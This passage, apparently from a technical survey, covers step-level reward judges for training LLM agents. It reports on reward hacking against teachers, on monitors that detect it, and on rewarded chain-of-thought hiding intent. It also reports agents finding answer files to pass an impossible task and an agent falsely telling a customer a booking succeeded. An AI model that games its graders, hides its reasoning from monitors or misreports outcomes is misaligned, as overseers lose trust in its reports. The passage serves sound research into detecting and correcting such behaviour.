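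Rewarding written reasoning may also teach the agent to write what the teacher approves of and stop showing how it reached its action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that reasoning can otherwise reveal things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had accidentally seen it in some training of recent OpenAI models.

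### Warning signs during training

Exploitation usually shows up as a gap between the teacher's scores and real success. Here is an invented training log for an agent that tags its own steps:

| Training step | Tasks completed | Average step reward | Steps per attempt | Steps tagged "reflecting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.30 | 22 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.45 | 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 57% | 0.62 | 26 | 24% |
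| 300 | 56% | 0.81 | 35 | 51% |

During the first 100 training steps, success and step reward rise together. After that, step reward nearly doubles while success barely changes. Attempts get longer, and one tag largely replaces the others, which suggests that the agent has found a kind of reflection the teacher approves regardless of its content. Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause. For example, attempts get longer when the agent stops giving up on difficult tasks. To tell the difference, someone has to read a sample of the agent's steps that have become more common. An inherited bias may not produce a gap between step reward and success, because step reward can level off once the agent has adopted the teacher's preference.

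The success rate should be measured on tasks outside the training set. With the 3B judge, Haosen Wang's 0.5B policy went from 24% to 39% correct on its training attempts, but its accuracy on new problems never rose above the starting level when it always chose the most probable token. The policy had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers it already favored. Attempts can also become shorter instead of longer, as in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run.

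A model can help search the logs if it compares responses from different points in training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that could read the tasks, responses and total scores but was not told which bias they had planted. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each training step in isolation found no hacking in three of the six runs.

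## Correcting the teacher with task outcomes and audits

Monitoring can show that an agent has begun to exploit its teacher, but the developer still has to correct the reward. One way is to let the teacher choose which steps to examine and to reward those steps only if they raise the agent's success rate.

### Letting outcomes set the reward

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues do this in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* with a method called PROVER. It works on groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded, and starts from the shortest successful attempt.

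1. The judge reads the successful attempt in full and short previews of the failed ones, which it can also search. It looks for a mistake that several failures share, then proposes the shortest segment of the successful attempt that avoids or solves it. The segment can contain up to four turns but not the final one.
2. The trainer restores the environment to the moment before the segment and runs eight continuations with the current agent. It then runs eight more from the moment after the segment.
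3. The trainer subtracts the first success rate from the second. If the difference is positive, it adds the difference to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise nothing changes.

Suppose three of eight attempts at the mug task succeed. PROVER subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. In several failed attempts, the agent picked up the wrong object, so the judge proposes the step in a successful attempt where the agent takes the mug. The agent succeeds in three of eight continuations from before that step and six of eight from after it. The bonus is the difference, 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, so taking the mug gets +1.00 and the other steps in that attempt keep +0.625.

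With so few continuations, the difference has a standard error of about 0.23, so a useless segment can earn a bonus by luck. Even if the true success rate is 3/8 on both sides, the average bonus is about 0.10, because a difference that is positive by chance adds credit but a negative one subtracts nothing. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their appendix.

They trained two Qwen3.5 models for 100 steps each. The tables give success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop and the share of correct answers on SearchQA, in percent.

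| Qwen3.5-2B | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.08 | 42.53 | 35.58 | 54.07 |
| GRPO with equal extra attempts | 84.05 | 39.00 | 37.75 | 53.60 |
| GiGPO | 85.82 | 44.60 | 36.17 | 55.53 |
| SPO-tree | 56.96 | 38.47 | 31.67 | 42.36 |
| SPO-chain | 75.87 | 47.80 | 27.67 | 50.45 |
| *CriticSearch* | 85.08 | 39.20 | 38.50 | 54.26 |
| PROVER | 90.80 | 47.67 | 39.83 | 59.43 |

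| Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.78 | 45.67 | 40.92 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with equal extra attempts | 93.28 | 44.93 | 41.17 | 59.79 |
| GiGPO | 97.01 | 40.87 | 41.83 | 59.90 |
| SPO-tree | 92.30 | 46.00 | 42.92 | 60.40 |
| SPO-chain | 94.28 | 47.47 | 39.92 | 60.55 |
| *CriticSearch* | 95.27 | 48.07 | 43.50 | 62.28 |
| PROVER | 98.26 | 47.93 | 47.00 | 64.40 |

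(The two SPO methods also estimate credit from later outcomes, but they divide attempts at fixed points instead of asking a judge where to look.)

PROVER beat GRPO in all six comparisons. Its extra attempts do not explain this, since GRPO with an equal number did no better on average than ordinary GRPO. The comparison with *CriticSearch* is most relevant to a developer with a teacher, because both methods used the same model, gpt-5.4-mini. *CriticSearch*, which used the model's verdicts on each step as the reward, raised the average by 0.2 points for the smaller agent and 2.2 for the larger. PROVER, which used the model only to propose segments, raised it by 5.4 and 4.3 points.

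The size of the rewards may explain part of that difference. *CriticSearch* divides the extra credit among the good steps, so with 20 good steps each would get only about 0.01, while a single PROVER segment can get several tenths. A fairer test would give the critic's verdicts a comparable weight. Each figure is an average over three evaluation runs, which apparently leaves out the variation between training runs.

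### Which judge to use, and what it costs

Jung and colleagues then trained the 4B agent with different judges. In one version, a program picked the segment at random, and the continuations still determined the bonus. The last column gives the share of SearchQA proposals that earned a bonus.

| Source of the proposals | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Earned a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.5% |
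| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 71.2% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 94.8 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 72.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 62.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 96.3 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 58.5% |

Every judge led to a better agent than random choice did, so the choice of where to look matters. The largest judge was not the best on any task. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but the results give no reason to pay for a frontier model in this role. The 9B judge, which a developer can run locally, did about as well as any other on ALFWorld but left the agent slightly worse than plain GRPO on WebShop.

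PROVER increased the amount of text the 4B agent generated by 2% on ALFWorld, 12% on WebShop and 17% on SearchQA. The mini judge cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, or at most about $11 for a full run. Each step took 10% longer than with GRPO on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA. PROVER can add more overhead with a weaker agent, because more of the agent's groups may contain one to three successes. In the 2B agent's ALFWorld run, the continuations amounted to three or four additional attempts per group, compared with at most one for the 4B agent.

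### What PROVER leaves uncorrected

PROVER needs an environment that the trainer can restore exactly. This is possible in a text game, but not after an agent has sent an email or changed a live website. Jung and colleagues tested only tasks with success-or-failure outcomes. PROVER also ignores groups in which every attempt fails, so it cannot help an agent that never succeeds.

The trainer discards negative estimates, so bad steps receive no penalty. In the mug task, a second look at the countertop would keep the full +0.625 if it happened in the successful attempt. Sensible steps in failed attempts still get a negative advantage.

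The judge still passes on its bias through its choice of segments. If it never proposes listing a folder before deleting files, that step never earns a bonus. Missing a bonus is milder than a teacher's penalty, since the outcome reward can still favor listing the folder. But a judge that keeps proposing one kind of useless step would reinforce that step, because even useless segments earn a small bonus on average.

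Small benefits are also hard to detect from outcomes. Suppose a check raises the success rate from 90% to 92%. The trainer would need about 1,600 continuations with the check and 1,600 without it to distinguish that difference from zero with 95% confidence. With eight, the trainer can identify only steps that greatly affect the success rate on the training tasks.

### Rubrics tuned against true outcomes

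When running continuations takes too much compute, a developer can use known outcomes to improve the teacher's instructions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a program called RubricForge. A judge uses a rubric, or list of criteria, to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A model then reads the attempts the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The program keeps a new rubric only if the judge's decisions match the outcomes of a separate set of attempts at least as often as they did with the best earlier rubric.

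The final, tuned rubric was tested on 62 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks, 52 of which had failed. Qwen2.5-7B served as both agent and judge. The judge passed nine of the failed attempts when it used a general-purpose rubric and six when it used the tuned one. In one of the three failures newly caught with the tuned rubric, the booking system had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded.

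False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of one third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and both versions rejected eight of the ten successful attempts. J, here measured on whole attempts, rose only from 0.03 to 0.08, so the better rubric made the judge slightly stricter but left it nearly uninformative. The experiment also tested only verdicts on whole attempts, so it doesn't establish that tuning helps with judging steps.

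Wahi had less success with rewriting a judge's instructions. The judge scored code from 54 software directories and matched the reference scores on 46.3% of them. After each of four revisions, it matched between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a judge was often more accurate when it gave its verdict first, so developers should test both orders.

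Tuning can also overfit the rubric to the examples used. Wahi's judge agreed with 80% of the scores on the 15 directories he used for tuning and, by implication, about 41% on the other 39. The drop may be partly due to a difference in labeling, because people scored the first 15 and a model scored the rest.

Rewording the criteria doesn't fix a bad way of combining their scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, under a weighted sum, models learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting many easy ones. In medicine and dialogue, requiring related criteria to be met together reduced the problem without rewording them. These results are for single responses, but an agent could similarly earn step rewards for politeness and planning while skipping a required check.

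A model that both solves tasks and writes the criteria for judging them can learn criteria that its own work easily meets. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses this by copying the environment and running several attempts at the same subtask. Training then rewards criteria that rank the successful attempts above the failed ones. Ranking suits methods such as GRPO, which learn from differences within a group of attempts. *AgentOmnia* (2026) warns that a judge can be accurate overall and still rank some attempts in the wrong order, which reinforces the worse attempt.

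### Checking the environment instead of the record

A rubric can't help a judge that lacks the necessary evidence. For example, an agent asked to take two photos on a phone may leave screenshots that show only the camera, and nobody could tell from these whether the photos exist.

In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes a checking task after the agent's attempt, such as looking for recent photos in the gallery. A second agent carries it out on the same phone and reports what it found. The judge compares this report with a summary of the original attempt and decides whether the original task succeeded. Checking a task is usually easier than completing it. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the agent V-Droid completed 66.7% of checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps.

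Across more than 3,000 attempts on three phone benchmarks, ProRe was right about the outcome 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record. An ablation shows how each addition changed the errors, as percentages of all attempts:

| What the judge used | Correct | Failures it passed | Successes it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record only | 88.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
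| A check from a general instruction | 89.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| A check the judge planned | 91.4 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| The same, with summarized claims | 93.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| The same, with repeated checks | 94.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Checking alone mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, probably because the judge takes it as proof of failure when the second agent searches the wrong place and finds nothing. The summaries and repeated checks reduced that problem.

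These results depended on which model was the judge. ProRe was 93.1% accurate on V-Droid's attempts with Gemini-2.5-Pro, but 85.0–87.7% accurate with three other models. Those three scores were below the 89.6% of the best judge that only read the record.

Verifiers for desktop tasks show a similar benefit when they can check the computer's state directly. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a verifier had to decide whether an agent had switched on "Do Not Disturb". The screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier inspected the system settings, ran several commands and correctly concluded that the agent had failed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that such checks raised this verifier's accuracy on a desktop benchmark from 84.7% to 92.9%.

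ProRe costs about $0.06 per task, or nearly $8 for a round of 128 attempts. Dai and colleagues left using it in reinforcement learning to future work. ProRe corrects the outcome rather than the step rewards. Checking after every step would disturb the attempt unless the trainer could copy the environment, and a correct description of the screen would not show whether a step was worth taking. In step-level training, ProRe may be most useful for supplying reliable outcomes to a method like PROVER where no program can check success.

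### Rules that overrule the teacher

When a program can check something reliably, its result should override the teacher's judgment. Wahi applies this principle to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions. A program first tests each proposed change, for example by checking that the required output format is intact. A teacher model then reviews the changes that pass, but it cannot approve one that the program rejected. Over about 50 rounds, the program blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because they had lowered the success rate.

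In agent training, rules can correct a teacher that is too harsh or too lenient. A purchase record could have reversed the penalties that the *TRIAGE* judge gave to successful purchases. If the rules treat failed commands as bad, an error message can also override a teacher's approval of one.

A model can also help correct the program. Cai and colleagues had a language model recheck answers that a rule had rejected, because rules often miss correct answers in an unexpected form. They used the disagreements to estimate how often the rule was wrong, then adjusted the policy updates accordingly. The adjustment did better than rechecking alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. Using only the model's verdicts as the reward did worse, on average, than using the rule.

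Rules don't correct errors of judgment. In one of Wahi's cases, a judge praised code as defensive because it caught every error, even though the code then silently discarded the errors. No simple rule distinguishes this from good error handling. Programs also depend on correct labels. When a bug marked faulty contracts as acceptable, Wahi's optimizer deleted the tax rules that had correctly identified the faults.

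Checkers therefore need their own tests. *OpenComputer* (2026) runs agents on its desktop tasks and uses the results to repair the programs that check success. Wahi adds tasks that agents cannot pass honestly. He got the idea after agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set that accidentally contained such a task. They had found files with the answers, and they scored 68.1% without access to those files. A developer training household agents could include a task that requires a mug in a house with no mug. Any reported success would reveal a fault in the environment or checker, but not a bias in the step rewards.

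### Calibrating the teacher on tasks with known answers

Developers can often check outcomes on some tasks but not on the ones that matter. In *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, Hu and colleagues alternate between using the checkable tasks to correct the teacher and using the corrected teacher to train the student on the others.

To correct the teacher, the trainer lets it write part of an answer to a checkable task and stops at a random token. It compares the teacher's next token with one from the student. A third model, fixed throughout training, chooses between them and finishes the answer. If the answer has reward R, between 0 and 1, the trainer uses the comparison with probability

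$$e^{(R-1)/\lambda}$$

where λ controls how strictly it favors good answers. With λ = 0.5, it always uses a comparison from a perfect answer but uses only 14% of those from answers with zero reward. Each comparison it uses moves a copy of the teacher toward the chosen token. The student then learns to match this corrected copy on the tasks without known answers.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best policy available to a model of its kind, even when direct imitation of the teacher would not. The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that the same correction is right for both sets of tasks. For agents, that second assumption is the one most likely to fail. For example, if the checkable tasks involve only private folders, their outcomes can't show that the teacher undervalues checks on shared ones. When the correction is only approximately right for the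 other tasks, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the mismatch.

Simpler forms of calibration use a small labelled sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) averages a judge's answer over different orders of the options, which removes any preference for the first or last. It then fits two parameters so that the judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right. This can correct overconfidence, but two parameters are too few to correct a separate bias for each kind of step.

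Known error rates can also correct an average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to adjust a measured success rate. Applied to steps, the estimated share of good ones is

$$\hat g = \frac{a - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

where a is the share the teacher accepts and FPR is its acceptance rate for bad steps. If the teacher accepts 65% of steps, with FPR = 0.4 and J = 0.5, about half of the steps are good. This helps a developer track progress, but it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. The estimate also needs a much larger labelled sample as J approaches zero.

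### Auditing each kind of step

A bias against one kind of step can survive all these corrections, so the developer should measure the teacher's errors separately for each kind. Two teachers with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that all eight judges passed too few citations on one criterion, between 42.9% and 72.0% when the correct figure was 79.3%. On factual support, three of them passed too many.

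The audit starts with a list of step types the developer cares about, such as listing a folder, rereading the task or asking the user a question. A program should find these steps by their commands, because a teacher that undervalues a type of step may also mislabel it. People then mark a sample of the steps as good or bad.

Suppose the teacher rejects 12 of 30 folder checks that people marked as good, and 30 of 300 good ordinary actions. Its rejection rate is 40% for the checks, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%, and 10% for the ordinary actions, with an interval of about 7% to 14%. The sample is large enough to show that the teacher rejects good checks more often, but not how much more often. Estimating the rate for checks to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 good checks.

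Random sampling is an inefficient way to find good checks. If checks make up 10% of steps and half of them are good, people would have to label about 600 random steps to get 30 good checks. If steps were selected by the command they run, so that people labeled only checks, they would need to label about 60. The developer also needs bad checks, to see whether the teacher accepts them more often than good ones. If the developer tests 20 kinds of step at the 95% level, about one would look unusual by chance, so any suspicious result needs to be tested again on a fresh sample. Extra model judges can't replace the human labels, because Yue and Vance found that a vote can preserve a blind spot the judges share.

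The correction depends on the error. If the teacher undervalues all checks equally, the developer can subtract the average reward for checks instead of the average for all steps. This would not help if the teacher accepts 30% of good checks and 50% of bad ones. If half the checks are good, the average reward for all checks is 0.4, so after subtraction good checks would get −0.1 on average and bad ones +0.1. In that case, the developer should switch off the step reward for checks and rely on the outcome reward until a revised teacher passes a new audit.

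An audit can't find a bias in a category that nobody listed. The developer may find some such biases by comparing how often the agent uses each command before and after training, because a useful habit that the teacher has trained away will have become rare. The developer can then test the agent on tasks where that habit matters, such as deletions in shared folders.

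## Deciding whether a teacher is worth its cost

A teacher is worth its cost if outcome rewards leave the agent choosing poor steps and no cheaper method corrects them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They put Qwen3-4B into the same situations before and after GRPO training and sampled 16 actions from each version. To score the actions, they computed the exact value of every move in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and ran each step's code against tests in DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task.

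| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained version chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted mistake, untrained version | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an inserted mistake, trained version | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained agent completed more tasks, but mainly because it recovered better from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues cut the number of turns to a quarter, it did slightly worse than the untrained agent on both tasks. An agent that has learned to repair mistakes is also a poor choice for work that nobody can undo, such as deleting files. These weaknesses are the best argument for adding step rewards.

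The step measures can score reasonable steps too low, though. The FrozenLake values assume perfect play afterwards, so a longer route that an imperfect agent can follow more reliably may score worse than a shorter one. In the programming task, submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail also scores poorly, although it can be a sensible first move when the agent has plenty of turns.

Accurate step rewards did help on FrozenLake, where training on the exact value of each move made the agent much less dependent on a generous turn limit. But developers rarely have exact values, and Zhu and colleagues found a much cheaper remedy. Their method, BudgetMix, draws a random turn limit for each task, from 10% to 100% of the normal one, and tells the agent the limit. Compared with ordinary training, it raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the normal limit and by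 about one point at the full limit. A developer who wants a teacher mainly to stop wasted steps should try BudgetMix first, while making sure the agent doesn't learn to skip useful checks.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GiGPO, the method by Feng and colleagues that compares actions from repeated situations, forms its groups after the attempts finish, so it needs no extra ones. *State2State* (2026) gives the advantage as

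$$A = A^{E} + \omega A^{S}$$

where A^E is the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, A^S compares the step with others taken from the same situation, and ω sets the weight of that comparison. To get A^S, the trainer subtracts the group's mean return and divides by its standard deviation, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

In the successful mug attempt, the discounted returns were 0.66 for the second look, 0.70 for taking the cup and 0.77 for taking the mug. They differ only because different numbers of steps remained, but normalization turns them into about −1.05, −0.29 and +1.35. GiGPO therefore has its own bias toward speed, and dividing by the standard deviation can make saving a few steps count as much as succeeding.

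That preference can remove the same useful habits that a teacher's bias can remove. Suppose listing a folder before deleting files takes one extra step and guarantees success. With a discount of 0.95, the step-level comparison favors listing the folder only if deleting immediately would fail more than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also tested GiGPO independently. The figures below are the percentages of tasks the agent solved at least once in eight attempts, with the full number of turns. BFCL tests calls to software functions, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

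| Task | GRPO, 4B | GiGPO, 4B | GRPO, 8B | GiGPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 72.4 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 59.0 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| BFCL | 30.2 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| InterCode-SQL | 46.0 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 45.6 |

The 8B agent did worse with GiGPO on all four tasks. A lack of repeated situations could explain why GiGPO fails to help with programming, but not why it hurts on FrozenLake, where the agent often returns to the same square. So although GiGPO improved results on ALFWorld and WebShop, it may not help in a new environment, even one with many repeated situations.

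### Tracing the agent's attention

When a language model writes a token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much each one influences the result. These weights are called attention. *AttnSR* (2026) starts at the last step of an attempt and follows the weights backward to estimate how much each earlier step mattered. Step k then receives the reward

$$s_k = 0.25\,C\,(R-\bar R)\,p_k$$

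R is the outcome reward, R̄ is its running average, and p_k is the step's share of the attention. C, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when attention is concentrated on a few steps and consistent across the model's layers.

Suppose the mug attempt succeeds when the average reward is 0.6, and C is 0.5. The trainer has 0.05 to divide among the first nine steps. If the agent attends to the step where it took the wrong cup when deciding to put that cup back, the earlier step might get a fifth of the total, or +0.01. Attention can show that a later step used an earlier one, but not that the earlier step helped. The sign of the reward comes from the outcome, so a mistake that later steps attend to earns credit when the attempt succeeds.

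The trainer needs access to the model's internal attention, so the method works only when developers control the model's software. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO completed 91.2% of ALFWorld tasks without these rewards and 97.1% with them. On ScienceWorld and WebShop the gains were small and not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Nobody has measured how much time and memory the method adds.

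The closest comparison to AttnSR that uses a teacher is TARL, in which a language model judges each turn. TARL solved 265 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, and AttnSR solved 266. Each result comes from one training run, so the one-task difference doesn't show which method is better, but AttnSR made no calls to a judge.

### Using other versions of the agent

A model's earlier versions also contain information about which steps training has favored. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score an action by comparing its probability before and after reinforcement learning:

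$$A(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(a\mid s)}$$

This is called the progress advantage. The constant β reflects how strongly training kept the model close to the reference. If training raised the probability of taking the mug from 0.3 to 0.75, the logarithm is +0.92. If it lowered the probability of taking the cup from 0.6 to 0.2, the logarithm is −1.10.

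Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the action's true advantage when the trained policy is optimal for the combination of its reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The proof holds even when the environment responds unpredictably, but real models are not optimal. The extension to methods without an explicit penalty is also weaker than it looks, because clipping limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it drifts over thousands of them.

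The method needs both versions of the model, and they must be neither too similar nor too different. Many developers do not publish their intermediate versions. Oh and colleagues report that the score beat dedicated reward models at choosing among finished attempts and predicting failure. They picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which may have inflated the results.

Oh and colleagues did not use the progress advantage to train agents. Earlier work had trained models on similar ratios, but they argue that those ratios can't be interpreted as rewards in the usual way when an environment responds unpredictably. Training a new agent on the progress advantage would also pass on whatever the earlier training run had taught, so if that run rewarded self-praise, the new agent would get a high score for it too.

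*GTR-Turbo* (2025) replaces GTR's external corrector, which cost $464 per run with GPT-4o, with a model made from the agent's own checkpoints, the versions that the trainer saves as training proceeds. One of its two variants works as follows:

1. The trainer merges all the checkpoints so far into one model. In the first round, this is just the untrained agent.
2. At each step, the agent and the merged model both write reasoning about the current situation. The environment carries out only the agent's action.
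3. The trainer stores the merged model's reasoning and trains the agent to imitate it, while PPO adjusts the agent's actions using rewards from the environment.

The other variant replaces imitation with a penalty for differing from the merged model's token probabilities.

GTR-Turbo's teacher, a model merged from the agent's own checkpoints, avoids fees to an outside provider, but the trainer still has to store and merge checkpoints and run a second model at every step. The merged model also adds no information from outside the agent's training. In the original GTR experiments, GPT-4o's corrections helped only when a program listed the correct formulas. GTR-Turbo's merged model receives only the same input as the agent, so it seems better suited to preventing a collapse in reasoning than to teaching a new skill. It is biased toward the agent's earlier behavior, including any mistake that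 all the checkpoints share.

### Letting the agent judge its own attempts

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues had software engineering agents compare their own failed attempts at fixing the same bug. The agent reads a correct fix and shortened records of two attempts, without its earlier reasoning, and decides which attempt made more useful progress. The trainer combines these comparisons into a ranking and uses it to adjust each failed attempt's reward by between −0.15 and +0.15. Successful attempts keep their reward of 1, so they always score higher than failed ones.

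The comparisons provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. But every step in an attempt gets the same extra reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The method also requires a correct fix for every training task.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Qwen3-14B solved 33.2% after 270 training steps with self-judging and 31.0% without it. Self-judging lengthened training by about 20%, but extra training time alone does not explain the gain, because training without self-judging for 400 steps, 48% more steps, reached only 32.1%. Qwen3-32B solved 35.5% with self-judging and 34.4% without it, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs.

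Self-judging introduces two biases. The judge probably shares the agent's blind spots, and it judges decisions using the correct fix, which the agent did not have. Its judgment also changes during training. Wu and colleagues repeatedly compared its choices with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Macro-F1 agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 and fell somewhat later in training.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

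A developer who has outcomes but no step labels can use the outcomes to train a separate judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called TIPS. The judge reads a finished attempt, writes its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It is rewarded only for predicting the outcome correctly. Training can still improve the step labels, because checking the steps often helps the judge predict the outcome.

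Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z gives about the true step labels Y. On the right, H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before reasoning, where R is the model's internal representation of the attempt at that point. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's final error rate, and H(D|Y,R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if the judge knew every true step label.

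For example, suppose success and failure are equally likely before reasoning, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the last term is zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the labels. But if the labels still leave an 80:20 chance of success, as they might in an agent task, the last term is 0.72 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't show that the reasoning contains any information about the labels.

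The results fit this explanation. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge on 3,200 solutions with known outcomes raised its score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2. On *AgentProcessBench*, its accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, still well below the 65.8% that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview reached without special training.

A judge can also learn to predict outcomes through shortcuts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its improved accuracy at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find mistakes in mathematical solutions peaked early and then declined. Such a judge is biased toward whatever happens to accompany success on the labelled tasks. Fan and colleagues used TIPS to find mistakes and choose among solutions, but did not train agents with its step labels.

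### How large the judge needs to be

A developer who does need a judge may be able to use one that doesn't generate text. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. Their judge receives a question, a response and one criterion, and the probe estimates the probability that the response meets it. Training adjusts the probe but not the language model.

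GPT-4o labelled 500 responses to science questions for about $2.43. Xie and colleagues used these labels to train probes, then used each probe as the reward when training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4o also graded the resulting models, and the untrained model scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
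| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

(The agreement figures for the probes come from versions trained on more labels.)

Judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7B probe and 25.0 hours with the 8B model that wrote verdicts. The full training run was only about 21% shorter with the probe, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of training took just as long. A developer should therefore measure how much of the total time judging takes before trying to speed it up.

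The two largest probes agreed most closely with GPT-4o but trained worse policies than the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that these larger probes gave nearly the same extreme score to many responses, so GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from. This is another reason to use a trial run to choose a judge.

The comparison with the 8B written verdicts is slightly biased toward the probes, because GPT-4o both labelled their training data and scored the final policies, so a probe could learn the evaluator's preferences. This bias can't fully explain the results, since the 8B probe had the same advantage and did worst. The experiments used single responses, so an agent's steps would need their own labels.

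Some commercial providers' terms of service also restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Before collecting labels from such a model, a developer should check whether the terms cover verdicts and scores as well as text that the agent will imitate. The same check is needed if the labels will be used to train a probe.

### Controls before crediting the teacher

An agent trained with a teacher may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher's judgment. Four comparisons can test the most likely ones:

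| Comparison | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards alone, with the same total budget | the agent had more computation |
| The same cold start, followed by outcome rewards alone | imitation produced the gain |
| The teacher's rewards, shuffled among steps | any additional reward would have helped |
| Tests on unseen tasks | the agent learned the training tasks |

A developer should count all the time and money the teacher adds. If judging lengthens each training step from 100 to 120 seconds, the developer should compare 300 steps with the teacher to 360 without it, since both take 10 hours. If the teacher is a commercial model, the run without it should get as much extra training as the teacher's fees would buy.

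The agent should be tested before and after the cold start, so that the cold start's effect can be separated from that of the step rewards. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks at first, 62% after the cold start, 75% after outcome-based training, and 78% when that training also uses the teacher's step rewards. The teacher's data may have helped a great deal in the cold start, but its step rewards added only three percentage points. It would then make sense to keep the cold start and drop the step rewards.

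Different ways of shuffling the teacher's labels test different things. Shuffling them within an attempt keeps the number of approved steps the same but changes which steps get credit. If the agent learns just as well, the teacher's choice of steps did not matter. This test works only if the trainer credits each step separately, because the shuffle doesn't change the attempt's total reward. Shuffling only among steps of the same kind tests whether the teacher contributes more than a preference for certain kinds of step. If the agent still learns just as well, a program that rewards those kinds of step could replace the teacher.

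AttnSR and self-judging both passed tests of this type. On ALFWorld, rewarding steps by their position raised success by 1.1 points, while rewarding them by attention raised it by 5.8. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the 14B agent scored 30.9% when trained with random rewards of the same size, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

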